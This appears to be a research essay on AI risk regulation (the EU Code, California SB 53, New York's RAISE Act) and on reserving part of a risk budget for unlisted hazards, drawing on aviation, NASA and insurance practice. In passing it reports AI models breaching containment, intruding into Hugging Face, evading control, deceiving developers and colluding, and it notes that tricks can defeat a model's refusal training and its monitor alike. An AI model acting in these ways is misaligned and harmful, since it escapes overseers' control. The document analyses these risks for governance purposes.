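A milder version of the broad reading would be workable. It would require the developer to explain to the AI Office why its search had been thorough enough to make the remaining risk tolerable. This would be useful, but much weaker than a numerical reserve, since the Code sets no figure for overall risk and lets developers express their estimates in words.

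### How new hazards can enter

Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if they have reason to doubt that the framework is adequate, for example after a serious incident or near miss involving their own or a similar model. The assessment considers whether the signatory's processes suit the risks of its models, both now and as it expects to build and use them over the next 12 months. It is therefore likely to affect unlisted hazards indirectly, by improving how the signatory searches for them.

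The list of risks should change more often. A developer must repeat the whole process, including risk identification, before it releases a new model and whenever something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must also do so at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. But the Code lets a developer reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and a busy team could easily decide that last year's list of risks qualifies.

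Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, but only as part of studying a risk the developer has already listed. If testers studying cyberattack risks notice that copies of the model collude to fix prices, the developer should take that into account the next time it compiles its list.

Incident reporting can cover unlisted hazards because the duty to report depends mainly on the harm done. A developer has 10 days to inform the AI Office after learning that its model directly or indirectly led to a death, and 15 days if it led to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The developer also has to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the news and social media. Reporting works only after the harm has occurred and someone has connected it to the model. It can miss harm that builds up gradually, as the damage from CFCs did for decades without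 any single event to report.

Near misses can give earlier warning, and developers must consider them when compiling their lists, but the reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Article 90 of the AI Act also allows the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, to issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then use its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model and require changes. The risk does not have to be one of the four specified ones or one that the developer has identified, so the alert is the Act's best route for a hazard that a developer has overlooked or prefers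 to ignore. But the panel must identify a particular risk, so a general worry that the list of specified risks is incomplete would not be enough.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. TIC en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents said that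 the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The Scientific Panel's members took up their posts in June. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked the companies about every containment breach by a model, any effects on the EU and any later changes to their risk assessments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work but mentions no qualified alert.

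Incidents and the panel have therefore both influenced enforcement within four months. But these requests concern loss of control, which was already one of the four specified risks, and none of these steps is known to have added a new hazard to a developer's list. The panel's first areas of work also largely follow the four specified risks. The main exception is "socio-technical risks", which the panel has grouped with harmful manipulation. Its members can also propose other topics.

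The AI Office may not hear about new hazards early enough to act on them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. That was in July, before the Commission could enforce the rules, but the developers' obligations had applied for almost a year.

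The Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments, and they asked for a unit to do it. They also recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years. A developer can add a new hazard to its own list much sooner, but the hazard cannot become a specified risk, with compulsory tiers, until someone amends the Code.

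### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws require developers that build the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the two laws define in almost identical words.

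The definition combines a level of harm with a list of conduct. In the text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the risk must be "foreseeable and material". A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

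- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list of conduct narrows the definition considerably. Without it, the definition would be a broad catch-all, because the harm figures include deaths from any foreseeable cause. If terrorists used a model to design and steer a swarm of armed drones that killed 60 people, the definition probably would not apply, because the weapon is not one of the four named kinds and humans were directing the model. It probably would not apply either if an AI system running a power grid made a mistake in midwinter and 60 people froze to death, since a mistake is not murder and nobody had lost control of the system.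 Nor would it cover 60 suicides over a year among users of a chatbot, because they are not a single incident. A signatory to the EU Code would at least have to consider the risk to mental health.

The list is more open when an AI system acts on its own. A model that evades control meets the conduct test whatever it does next, and an unsupervised model that commits murder meets it whatever method it uses. The definition therefore works fairly well as a catch-all for rogue AI, but poorly for accidents and new kinds of human misuse.

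California's legislators deliberately chose a narrower law. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments that merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. With a narrow definition, developers know what their frameworks have to cover, and a prosecutor can show that a framework is missing a required part. It is harder to prove that a developer has breached an open-ended duty to search for hazards, because the developer can nearly always produce a list and claim to have looked.

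The narrow definition also affects incident reporting. California requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. New York will use the same categories but give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. In either state, developers might not have to report the first deaths from an unlisted hazard, whereas the EU Code covers any death that a model has directly or indirectly led to.

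Neither state has an easy way to add a hazard to its definition of catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to three other definitions, which determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's law is a little more flexible. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office that must report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The office can also make rules to implement the law and may require developers to report or publish more information, but the law does not expressly let it add a new kind of conduct to the definition's list, so that would take another act of the legislature.

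## Holding back part of a total risk budget

The EU Code and the two state laws set no numerical limit on the total risk a developer may create. A developer or regulator that chose such a limit could divide only part of it among the listed hazards and hold back the rest for unlisted ones. Aircraft regulators have done something close to this for decades.

### The arithmetic

Let B be the risk budget, expressed as a yearly probability of severe harm, and let R be the reserve. The developer gives each listed hazard its own limit and chooses the limits so that

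sum of the listed limits = B − R.

If each listed risk stays within its limit and the unlisted risk is no greater than R, the total cannot exceed B. The developer can check the listed risks, at least roughly, by testing its models, but it has to assume that the unlisted risk is no greater than R.

Simple addition is accurate enough here because severe harms are rare. If the hazards are independent and have probabilities p1 to pn, the exact probability that at least one of them causes a severe harm is

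1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

For four independent hazards with risks of 3, 3, 2 and 2 in 100,000, the combined risk is only about 4 in a billion less than the sum of 10 in 100,000. Addition would overstate the combined risk of common events much more, since two independent risks of 30 per cent combine to 51 per cent, not 60.

The budget also holds if the hazards are not independent, since overlap only lowers the total risk. If the other three hazards only ever struck in the same years as one of the largest, the total would be 3 in 100,000. But overlap makes the bad years worse, because a country might face an epidemic and a cyberattack on its hospitals at once. A budget based only on whether a severe harm occurs treats such a year the same as a year with one disaster. A developer worried about combined disasters would need a second, smaller budget for harms of that size.

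Dependence can cause larger errors within the individual estimates. Suppose a request for help with a weapon succeeds only if it gets past both the model's training to refuse and a separate monitor, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, 1 request in 10,000 succeeds. If half of the tricks that defeat the model also defeat the monitor, 1 in 200 succeeds. Adding up the estimates is still valid, but an estimate that assumed independence would be 50 times too low.

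The list may also miss some combinations of hazards. One team might estimate the risk of cyberattacks by criminals and another the risk that a model escapes control, but both might leave out the risk that an escaped model hires criminals. The reserve has to cover that risk, even though both hazards are on the list.

### A hundred assumed failures in civil aviation

The best-known budget of this kind limits catastrophic failures in aircraft systems, meaning those that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so they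 allowed 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together.

To check a design against that total, an engineer would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators considered onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them:

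1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour for each.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the figure. Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, calls the figure of one hundred an arbitrary assumption, made because nobody can tell whether a design stays within the total risk budget until they have analysed all its systems together. However, a contributor to the thread *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, on a safety engineers' mailing list, attributes the figure to about three decades of post-war experience and traces it to a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye.

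The assumed number of failure conditions creates a reserve. Suppose a manufacturer finds 60 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit of 1 in a billion. Together they use up 60 parts in a billion, which leaves 40 for conditions the manufacturer has missed. The limit for each condition stays the same however many the manufacturer finds, so it cannot share those 40 among the known conditions and gains nothing by listing fewer.

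If there are actually 130 conditions, all at their limits, the total is 130 in a billion, or about 1 in 7.7 million flight hours, which is 30 per cent over the target. The regulator could meet the target by tightening each limit to about 0.77 in a billion. It might not need to, since many conditions will be well below their limits. If the 130 conditions averaged half the limit, they would total 65 in a billion.

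The danger is greater if nobody has found the extra 30 conditions, because then nobody has held them to 1 in a billion. If they averaged 1 in 100 million each, they would add 300 in a billion to the 100 in a billion from the known conditions, making the total four times the target. Assuming a hundred conditions leaves room for some that the manufacturer hasn't found, but only if those are about as unlikely as the others.

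In aviation, there are some grounds for expecting that. The FAA's guidance allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, so even an overlooked condition will often occur only if two or more things go wrong. The FAA also recommends design margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". It warns that failures may not be as independent as the calculations assume, so it asks manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire that damages neighbouring systems or a maintenance error that affects several at once. These studies sometimes reveal failures that nobody would otherwise have foreseen.

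The FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to about three times the 1 in a billion limit, and sometimes more, as being "on the order of" the limit. A hundred conditions at 3 in a billion each would add up to three times the target. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole system have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the combination of numerical limits, fail-safe design and engineering judgement, but much weaker evidence for the division by a hundred on its own.

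The hundred may also be out of date. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, another contributor calls the resulting limit a legacy number and suggests it could be 10 to 100 times too permissive, partly because modern aircraft may have many more parts that can fail catastrophically. This is one engineer's rough estimate, but the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) makes a related point, that aircraft systems are much more integrated than they were in 1970. It tightens the rules partly to stop hazards from falling into gaps between the requirements for different systems. The International Federation of Airworthiness also divides by a hundred when explaining the 1 in a billion limit that European regulators plan to use for some electric air taxis. It describes the hundred as an assumption about a typical large aircraft, and adds that manufacturers can now use live operating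 data to keep re-examining such assumptions.

An AI developer would have less reason than an aircraft manufacturer to assume that a hazard missing from its list is small. AI has no long service record and no equivalent of aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures. The aviation figures also concern failures and errors, and the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events it asks manufacturers to consider, but biological weapons and cyberattacks involve people who look for whatever the developer has overlooked.

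### An invented budget for an AI developer

Suppose a developer accepts a 10 in 100,000 chance per year that its models cause a severe harm. It allots 3 of those 10 parts to biological weapons, 3 to cyberattacks and 2 to loss of control, and keeps 2 in reserve. All of these figures are invented.

The developer then lists a fourth hazard, attacks with AI-guided drone swarms, and estimates its risk at 1 in 100,000. It can take that amount from the reserve, lower the limits for other hazards to keep the reserve unchanged, or raise the total budget.

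| Parts in 100,000 a year | Before | Draw down the reserve | Tighten other limits | Raise the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drone swarms | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reserve | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **10** | **11** |

Drawing down the reserve is reasonable if the developer had drone swarms in mind when it set the reserve at 2. The reserve already covered the risk from drones, so moving that risk onto the list leaves less for the reserve to cover. But if the hazard came as a surprise, the developer's list was less complete than it thought, which is a reason to keep the reserve at 2 or even increase it. A developer that always draws down would have no reserve left after one more hazard of the same size, even if many others remained undiscovered.

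Tightening the other limits keeps both the total and the reserve, but it is expensive. To cut cyberattack risk from 3 parts to 2.5, the developer might have to strengthen its safeguards, restrict who can use a model, or delay the next one. It may not be able to reduce the risk quickly, especially if it has already released a model that anyone can download. A sensible compromise would be to draw on the reserve immediately and set a date for restoring it.

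Raising the total is the hardest choice to defend. The 10 parts in this budget already covered every hazard, listed or not, so naming one of them does not widen the budget's scope. The developer might respond that the total now covers more hazards, and Koessler and colleagues do argue that a limit should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers, other things being equal. That reasoning could justify a higher limit for four hazards than for three, but only when the limit applies solely to listed hazards. A regulator might still raise the total for a reason unrelated to drones, such as AI having become more beneficial.

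The estimated risk of the new hazard can also exceed the reserve. If drone swarms turn out to carry a risk of 4 parts, the whole reserve does not cover them. With the other three hazards at their limits, the total risk was already at least 12 parts before anyone listed drone swarms, so the developer was over its budget without knowing it.

The same accounting should apply when a developer takes a hazard off its list, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025. The hazard's share of the budget should go into the reserve, because the risk is still there. If the developer divided that share among the remaining hazards, it could loosen their limits by shortening the list. The aviation system avoids this problem by fixing the limit for each condition.

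### What AI risk researchers have proposed

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contains the proposal closest to such a budget. It defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and says this should be expressed as a probability and severity of harm over a period of time. Ideally, regulators would set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do so, the paper recommends that developers publish their own and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

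Campos and colleagues compare this tolerance to a budget that developers may divide among different capabilities. A company that wants a model to be especially good at coding might allow a larger share for cyberattack risk. It would then use expert judgement and models of how harm could occur to turn each share into a test score and a required level of protection. In their fictional example, a model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity test must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent.

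A reserve would be the only part of the budget that the developer could not turn into a test score, because it corresponds to no particular capability. Campos and colleagues instead address unknown hazards through open-ended testing by people inside and outside the company. If the testers find a serious new risk, the developer analyses it and revises its thresholds. This should leave fewer hazards unidentified, but Campos and colleagues set aside none of the budget for those the testers miss.

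They also mistake the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flying, for the acceptable frequency of all catastrophic accidents. In the FAA's guidance, that limit applies to each failure condition, and the historical target for all of them together was a hundred times higher, or one per 1,142 years. If AI regulators borrowed the figure as a limit on all hazards together, it would be a hundred times stricter than the aviation target. They could apply it to each hazard instead, but would then have to assume a number of hazards to work out the total risk they were allowing.

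Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that a developer does not spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a worse one. They also recommend that the limit specify a period. A year would suit business planning, but terrorists might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and a one-year limit would miss that harm. In a risk budget, the missed harm would belong under the listed hazard rather than in the reserve, because the developer has already identified the hazard and only measured it over too short a period.

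Companies have not settled how to add up risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and that the rules for judging them together are often absent or implicit. Established methods include weighted sums and calculations that allow for links between risks, but few researchers have examined whether these work for advanced AI. Deaths from a weapon, losses from a cyberattack, discrimination and a gradual loss of public trust have no obvious common unit, and some of these harms are very hard to quantify.

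A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by budgeting for one kind of harm, such as events that kill more than a thousand people. The reserve then covers unlisted hazards only if they cause that kind of harm, so it cannot make up for a definition of harm that is too narrow. For example, a slow concentration of power that killed nobody would use up none of the reserve, however bad the result.

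*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a system for monitoring AI after release that sets separate risk budgets for an AI system's data, hardware and models. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the three risks only approximately add up to the whole, and that any shortfall must fit within the total budget. This provision for a shortfall is the nearest thing to a reserve in any of these proposals, but they do not give it a size or assign it to unlisted hazards. Their total is also the sum of the component budgets, so adding a component, such as the tools that a model uses, raises the total unless someone cuts another budget.

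None of these proposals sets a numerical reserve for unlisted hazards, and no developer's published framework appears to either. The EU Code's safety margin applies to risks that a developer has identified, so it is not such a reserve. Most frameworks don't even set a total risk budget from which a developer could hold back a part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one company 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain. This would be a real improvement, but the company could not hold back part of a total unless it also limited the sum of these maximums.

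### Is a reserve only a stricter limit?

Nobody can measure how much of a reserve is in use. In the hypothetical budget, the developer could not test whether its unlisted risk is 2 or 20 parts in 100,000. The reserve changes only its limit on listed hazards, which falls from 10 parts to 8. A critic could fairly say that the reserve is just a stricter limit on listed hazards.

A defender of the reserve can accept this description, because the reserve is meant to make the limit stricter. A developer cannot directly control a risk that it has not identified, but it can reduce the risks it knows about to leave room for one. Suppose the unlisted risk is 2 parts. A developer that uses all 10 parts of its budget on listed hazards creates a total risk of 12. If it holds back 2 parts, the total is 10, which is within the budget.

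The defence depends on how accurate the guess about unlisted risk is. If that risk is 50 parts, the reserve only reduces the total from 60 to 58, at considerable expense. The developer would do better to spend the money on looking for the missing hazards or on safeguards that work against many kinds of harm. If the unlisted risk is close to zero, the developer has given up useful products for a danger that hardly exists. The developer therefore needs outside evidence for the size of the reserve, such as the records of other industries. Without it, the developer can say only that it will stay within its budget if its guess is right.

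Errors in the estimates for listed hazards are a more immediate problem. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and a reserve of 2 parts lowers the limit on listed risk by only a fifth. If the true risks were three times the estimates, listed hazards that appeared to use 8 parts would use 24. A reserve of this size would not make much difference unless the developer already had safety margins large enough to cover such errors.

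For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits only to inform decisions for now, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. A reserve could also take effect by lowering those thresholds, rather than as a number that someone checks before each release. A developer with 8 parts to divide instead of 10 should require stronger safeguards at a somewhat lower level of ability in biology or cyberattack.

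Even a rough reserve shows how much of a developer's caution is for unlisted hazards, which an ordinary strict limit does not. A developer that publishes a reserve of 2 parts is publicly estimating how much risk its list leaves out. Outsiders can ask for its reasons, and later discoveries can prove the estimate wrong, as the drone estimate of 4 parts would.

### Pressure to spend the reserve

Suppose a model is ready for release, but its estimated cyberattack risk is 4 parts in 100,000 and the limit is 3. Better safeguards would take three months, and a competitor is about to launch. If the company lends 1 part from its reserve to the cyberattack allowance, it can release the model on time and still report that it is within its total budget.

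Koessler and colleagues warn that any limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that wants to use up its reserve does not even have to distort an estimate, because nobody can identify the hazard that the reserve is for. Years without severe harm are weak evidence that the unlisted risk is low, though they will make the reserve look unnecessary. If that risk were 1 in 500 a year, a hundred times the reserve, the company would still have a 98 per cent chance of going ten years without a severe harm from it.

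The reserve would also have few defenders inside the company. Campos and colleagues recommend making a named manager responsible for each identified risk, which leaves nobody responsible for the unidentified ones. They suggest dividing the budget partly by each capability's expected benefits and the company's strategic priorities. A team working on coding can argue for a larger share on those grounds, but no product depends on the reserve.

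Some of their other recommendations would help. They want a chief risk officer who advises and challenges senior managers but does not make release decisions, and a board that oversees both. They also want companies to do most of their risk work before the final training run, when the release date creates less pressure. A company could make the chief risk officer responsible for the reserve, fix its size before training, and require board approval for any withdrawal.

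The reserve would also need a rule about what withdrawals are for. A developer could draw on it to list a new hazard, because that risk was already in the total and only moves from one part of the budget to another. It could not draw on it to cover an overrun on a listed hazard such as cyberattacks, because the cyberattack risk has grown and the unlisted risk is no smaller. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle by which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Under this principle, a developer could offset the extra cyberattack risk against a real cut in biological risk and leave the reserve intact, but it could not offset it against the reserve, where no risk has been reduced.

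Banerjee and Raju show how easily a company could hide such an overrun. If it checks only the total, unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another, so they also require each component to stay within its own limit. A developer with a reserve would likewise need to check both the total and each component, and outsiders would need to see the separate figures.

An aircraft manufacturer has less opportunity to divert the allowance for unlisted failures, because the regulator sets the limit for each failure condition. Both Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues think that regulators should ultimately set the limits for AI too. Until they do, the company that would profit from using the reserve also decides whether to use it.

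## Sizing the reserve from other industries' records

A NASA method could help a developer decide how large a reserve should be. Its engineers estimated how far the calculated risk of past systems fell short of the true risk, and they use the shortfall to set a margin for new ones. Insurers and banks hold money against events that their models leave out. Nuclear regulators also face risks missing from their models, but mostly handle them without a numerical allowance.

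### How NASA estimates what a risk model left out

Engineers usually calculate a spacecraft's risk by adding up the probabilities of the failures they have identified, so the total leaves out any they have missed. Space programmes routinely keep reserves of money, time and weight for surprises. But safety policies for spacecraft and nuclear reactors have traditionally required no such margin for the probability of an accident, as Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

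They set out to estimate one. It has to cover unknown risks, which nobody has identified, and "underappreciated" ones, which people have identified but wrongly consider unlikely or mild. They express the size of the problem as a factor:

factor = total risk ÷ known risk, when the system first operates.

Benjamin and colleagues take their most detailed evidence from the Space Shuttle. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA analysts built a thorough risk model and later used it to calculate, in hindsight, the chance of losing the crew on each earlier flight. For the first flight, it was 1 in 12. To remove the effect of hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues changed the probabilities of two hazards, the solid rocket motor failure that destroyed Challenger and the debris that fatally damaged Columbia. They substituted the much lower probabilities that applied to the improved Shuttle of later years,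 which reduced the total risk for the first flight to 1 in 42. They estimated that by the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time.

The factor of 5 therefore compares two versions of one model. Actual forecasts were sometimes wrong by much more. One firm estimated in 1982 that the chance of losing a crew was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a year later another put it at about 1 in 35. If the true figure was 1 in 12, the first forecast was too low by a factor of at least 80 and the second by a factor of about 3. Multiplying by five would have been enough for the second forecast but far too little for the first.

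Most rockets had no advance risk estimate, so Benjamin and colleagues compared early failures with later ones. Among 15 families of rockets, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with a long-run rate of about 7 per cent. Part of the drop came from ordinary improvements, which typically reduced known risks by a factor of about 2. The researchers attribute the rest to hazards that engineers had missed or misjudged.

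Nuclear power allows a comparison of forecast and outcome. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study* predicted one core melt in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000, about four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate about 10 times the prediction.

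| Record | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, before 25th flight | Risk model with and without hindsight | About 5 |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | Early and later failure rates | About 10 |
| Atlas rockets | Early and later failure rates | About 3 |
| Delta rockets | Early and later failure rates | About 1 |
| Nuclear reactors | Core melts and the 1975 prediction | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | Early and mature failure rates | About 6 |
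| US Army systems | Early and mature failure rates | About 3 |

The nuclear figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on only three accidents, which are compatible with any factor from just under 1 to about 12. The 1975 study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Benjamin and colleagues halved the raw ratios for the last two rows because they assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of 2.

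### What raises or lowers the factor

The Soviet Union rushed the development of Soyuz and Molniya early in the Cold War. Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Most of the unexpected problems had therefore already appeared on Thor before Delta first flew.

Benjamin and colleagues draw on cases like these and earlier accident research to identify several things that raise the factor. Design problems include complicated connections between subsystems, new technology, and scaling a design up beyond what its engineers understand. The factor also tends to be higher when managers put cost and schedule ahead of safety, when information does not flow freely up the hierarchy, and when nobody properly oversees the suppliers. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's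 software used metric units and another's used imperial ones. Benjamin and colleagues give particular weight to unrealistic deadlines and budgets.

They turn these observations into guidelines. The last column below shows how much of a limit on total risk a developer would have to hold back at each factor.

| Conditions | Factor | Share held back |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk levelled off | 1 | None |
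| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | About 2 | 1/2 |
| New technology, with either moderate time pressure or a firm priority on safety | About 3 | 2/3 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 5 | 4/5 |
| Technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, safety clearly second | Up to 10 | Up to 9/10 |

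These are rounded judgements. For instance, the guidelines cite Delta as the basis for a factor of 2, although the analysis of Delta's record found a factor of about 1. There were also too few programmes to tell which of the many influences mattered most, and the analysts already knew how often each programme's rockets had failed when they judged how well it had been managed.

### A full calculation, and what happens with experience

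NASA sets two limits on total risk, described in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014). The safety threshold is the highest risk NASA will tolerate when a system first flies, and NASA uses it in deciding whether to acquire the system. The safety goal is a stricter, long-run limit, and a programme has to keep making safety improvements until it reaches that goal.

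In its *System Safety Handbook*, NASA (2014) works through an example with a threshold of 0.01, or a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight, and a factor of 5. The limit on calculated risk before the first flight is

0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.002.

The margin is the remaining 0.008. A design with a calculated risk of 0.005, only half the threshold, would still fail because its estimated total risk would be 5 × 0.005 = 0.025.

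As the system flies, failures and near misses reveal the missing hazards, and engineers fix them. NASA expects this to take about 125 flights, by which time known risk should also have halved. The limit on calculated risk therefore falls gradually to 0.001, which is the safety goal. After N flights it is approximately

0.002 × e^(−0.0055N),

or 0.0015 after 50 flights.

The margin shrinks from 0.008 to nothing over this period, but NASA does not make it available for known hazards. The limit on known hazards gets tighter, and the total risk that NASA will tolerate falls by nine-tenths. If engineers discover a new hazard, they add it to the calculated risk. If the calculated risk then exceeds its limit, they have to reduce it, much as the developer in the drone example could tighten its other limits. Dezfuli and colleagues allow a looser limit only if changes to the organisation or programme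 justify a smaller margin. They also require the unit that imposes the limit to justify the margin, so that the unit under pressure to fly does not choose its own allowance.

The margin is less cautious than NASA's other reserves. Cost and schedule reserves should be large enough to give a 70 per cent chance of staying within them, but the risk margin is only a best estimate, because NASA thought a more confident figure would be too hard to justify. A system could easily turn out worse than the estimate. The guidelines are also only suggestions, and the handbook's own example about low Earth orbit misapplies them, using a factor of 2 where the closest row of its table gives 3. With the right factor, the threshold would have been 0.06 instead of 0.04.

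The margin also probably should not always shrink to nothing. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, warn that unknown risks may never become insignificant, since every modification can introduce new ways to fail. On the Shuttle, for example, NASA had to stop using CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas, to apply foam to the fuel tank. More foam then broke off and hit the spacecraft, and the estimated risk to the crew rose by about 80 per cent. Before the 87th flight, the true risk was still about three times the known risk.

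A later proposal does without a fixed factor. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, start from what experts believe about a system's total risk, given the record of similar systems, and work out how much of it the model fails to explain. If experts expect a 30 per cent chance of failure and the known causes account for 10 per cent, the chance of failure from unknown causes is

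(0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 22 per cent,

assuming that known and unknown causes are independent. This works for rockets because launch failure rates have historically levelled off at about 1 in 200, so few people would believe a claim of 1 in 1,000 for a new design. AI developers have no comparable record to start from.

### Insurers' loading for events not in data

Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, an insurer must set aside enough money to cover the probability-weighted average cost of future claims across all possible outcomes. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) warned insurers that projecting from past claims is unlikely to be enough on its own, because some possible events have never appeared in the data. The PRA's *Supervisory Statement SS5/14* calls these "events not in data" instead of using the older term "extreme events", because an event can be missing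 from the data without being extreme or rare.

Insurers can choose how to allow for such events. A common approach treats the data as a distribution with its worst part cut off, and Kirk and Krvavych (2016), in *‘ENID Loading’*, explain how to estimate what is missing. The actuary needs to know how much the cost of claims varies, how lopsided the distribution is, and how rare an event the data can be trusted to represent. If the data cover only events that happen at least once in 20 years, they show the lower 95 per cent of the distribution. The extra amount, or loading, is

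(average of the whole distribution ÷ average of the lower 95 per cent) − 1.

In their example, the observed costs have a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the average, and the loading comes to 5.7 per cent. An insurer that had set aside £100 million would add £5.7 million.

The result depends heavily on the third input. If the actuary assumes that the data represent everything up to a 1-in-200-year event, the loading for typical reserves falls below 0.75 per cent, at least under a common assumption about the shape of the distribution. To justify a loading of 3 per cent on a fairly typical reserve, the insurer would have to say that it can foresee nothing rarer than a 1-in-12-year event. No calculation settles how far an insurer can foresee, so Kirk and Krvavych say actuaries still have to justify that choice. Kirk recalls that when the Lloyd's of London insurance market was writing its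 guidance in 2009, his starting point was "Surely it can't be a big number", but early market figures were 3 to 5 per cent.

Insurers can eventually check whether their loadings were sufficient by comparing them with actual claims. But the method extends the distribution of familiar losses, so it is poor at anticipating new kinds of loss. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Lloyd's lost billions of pounds, much of it on asbestos and pollution claims under policies written decades earlier. A 5 per cent loading on those policies would have made little difference.

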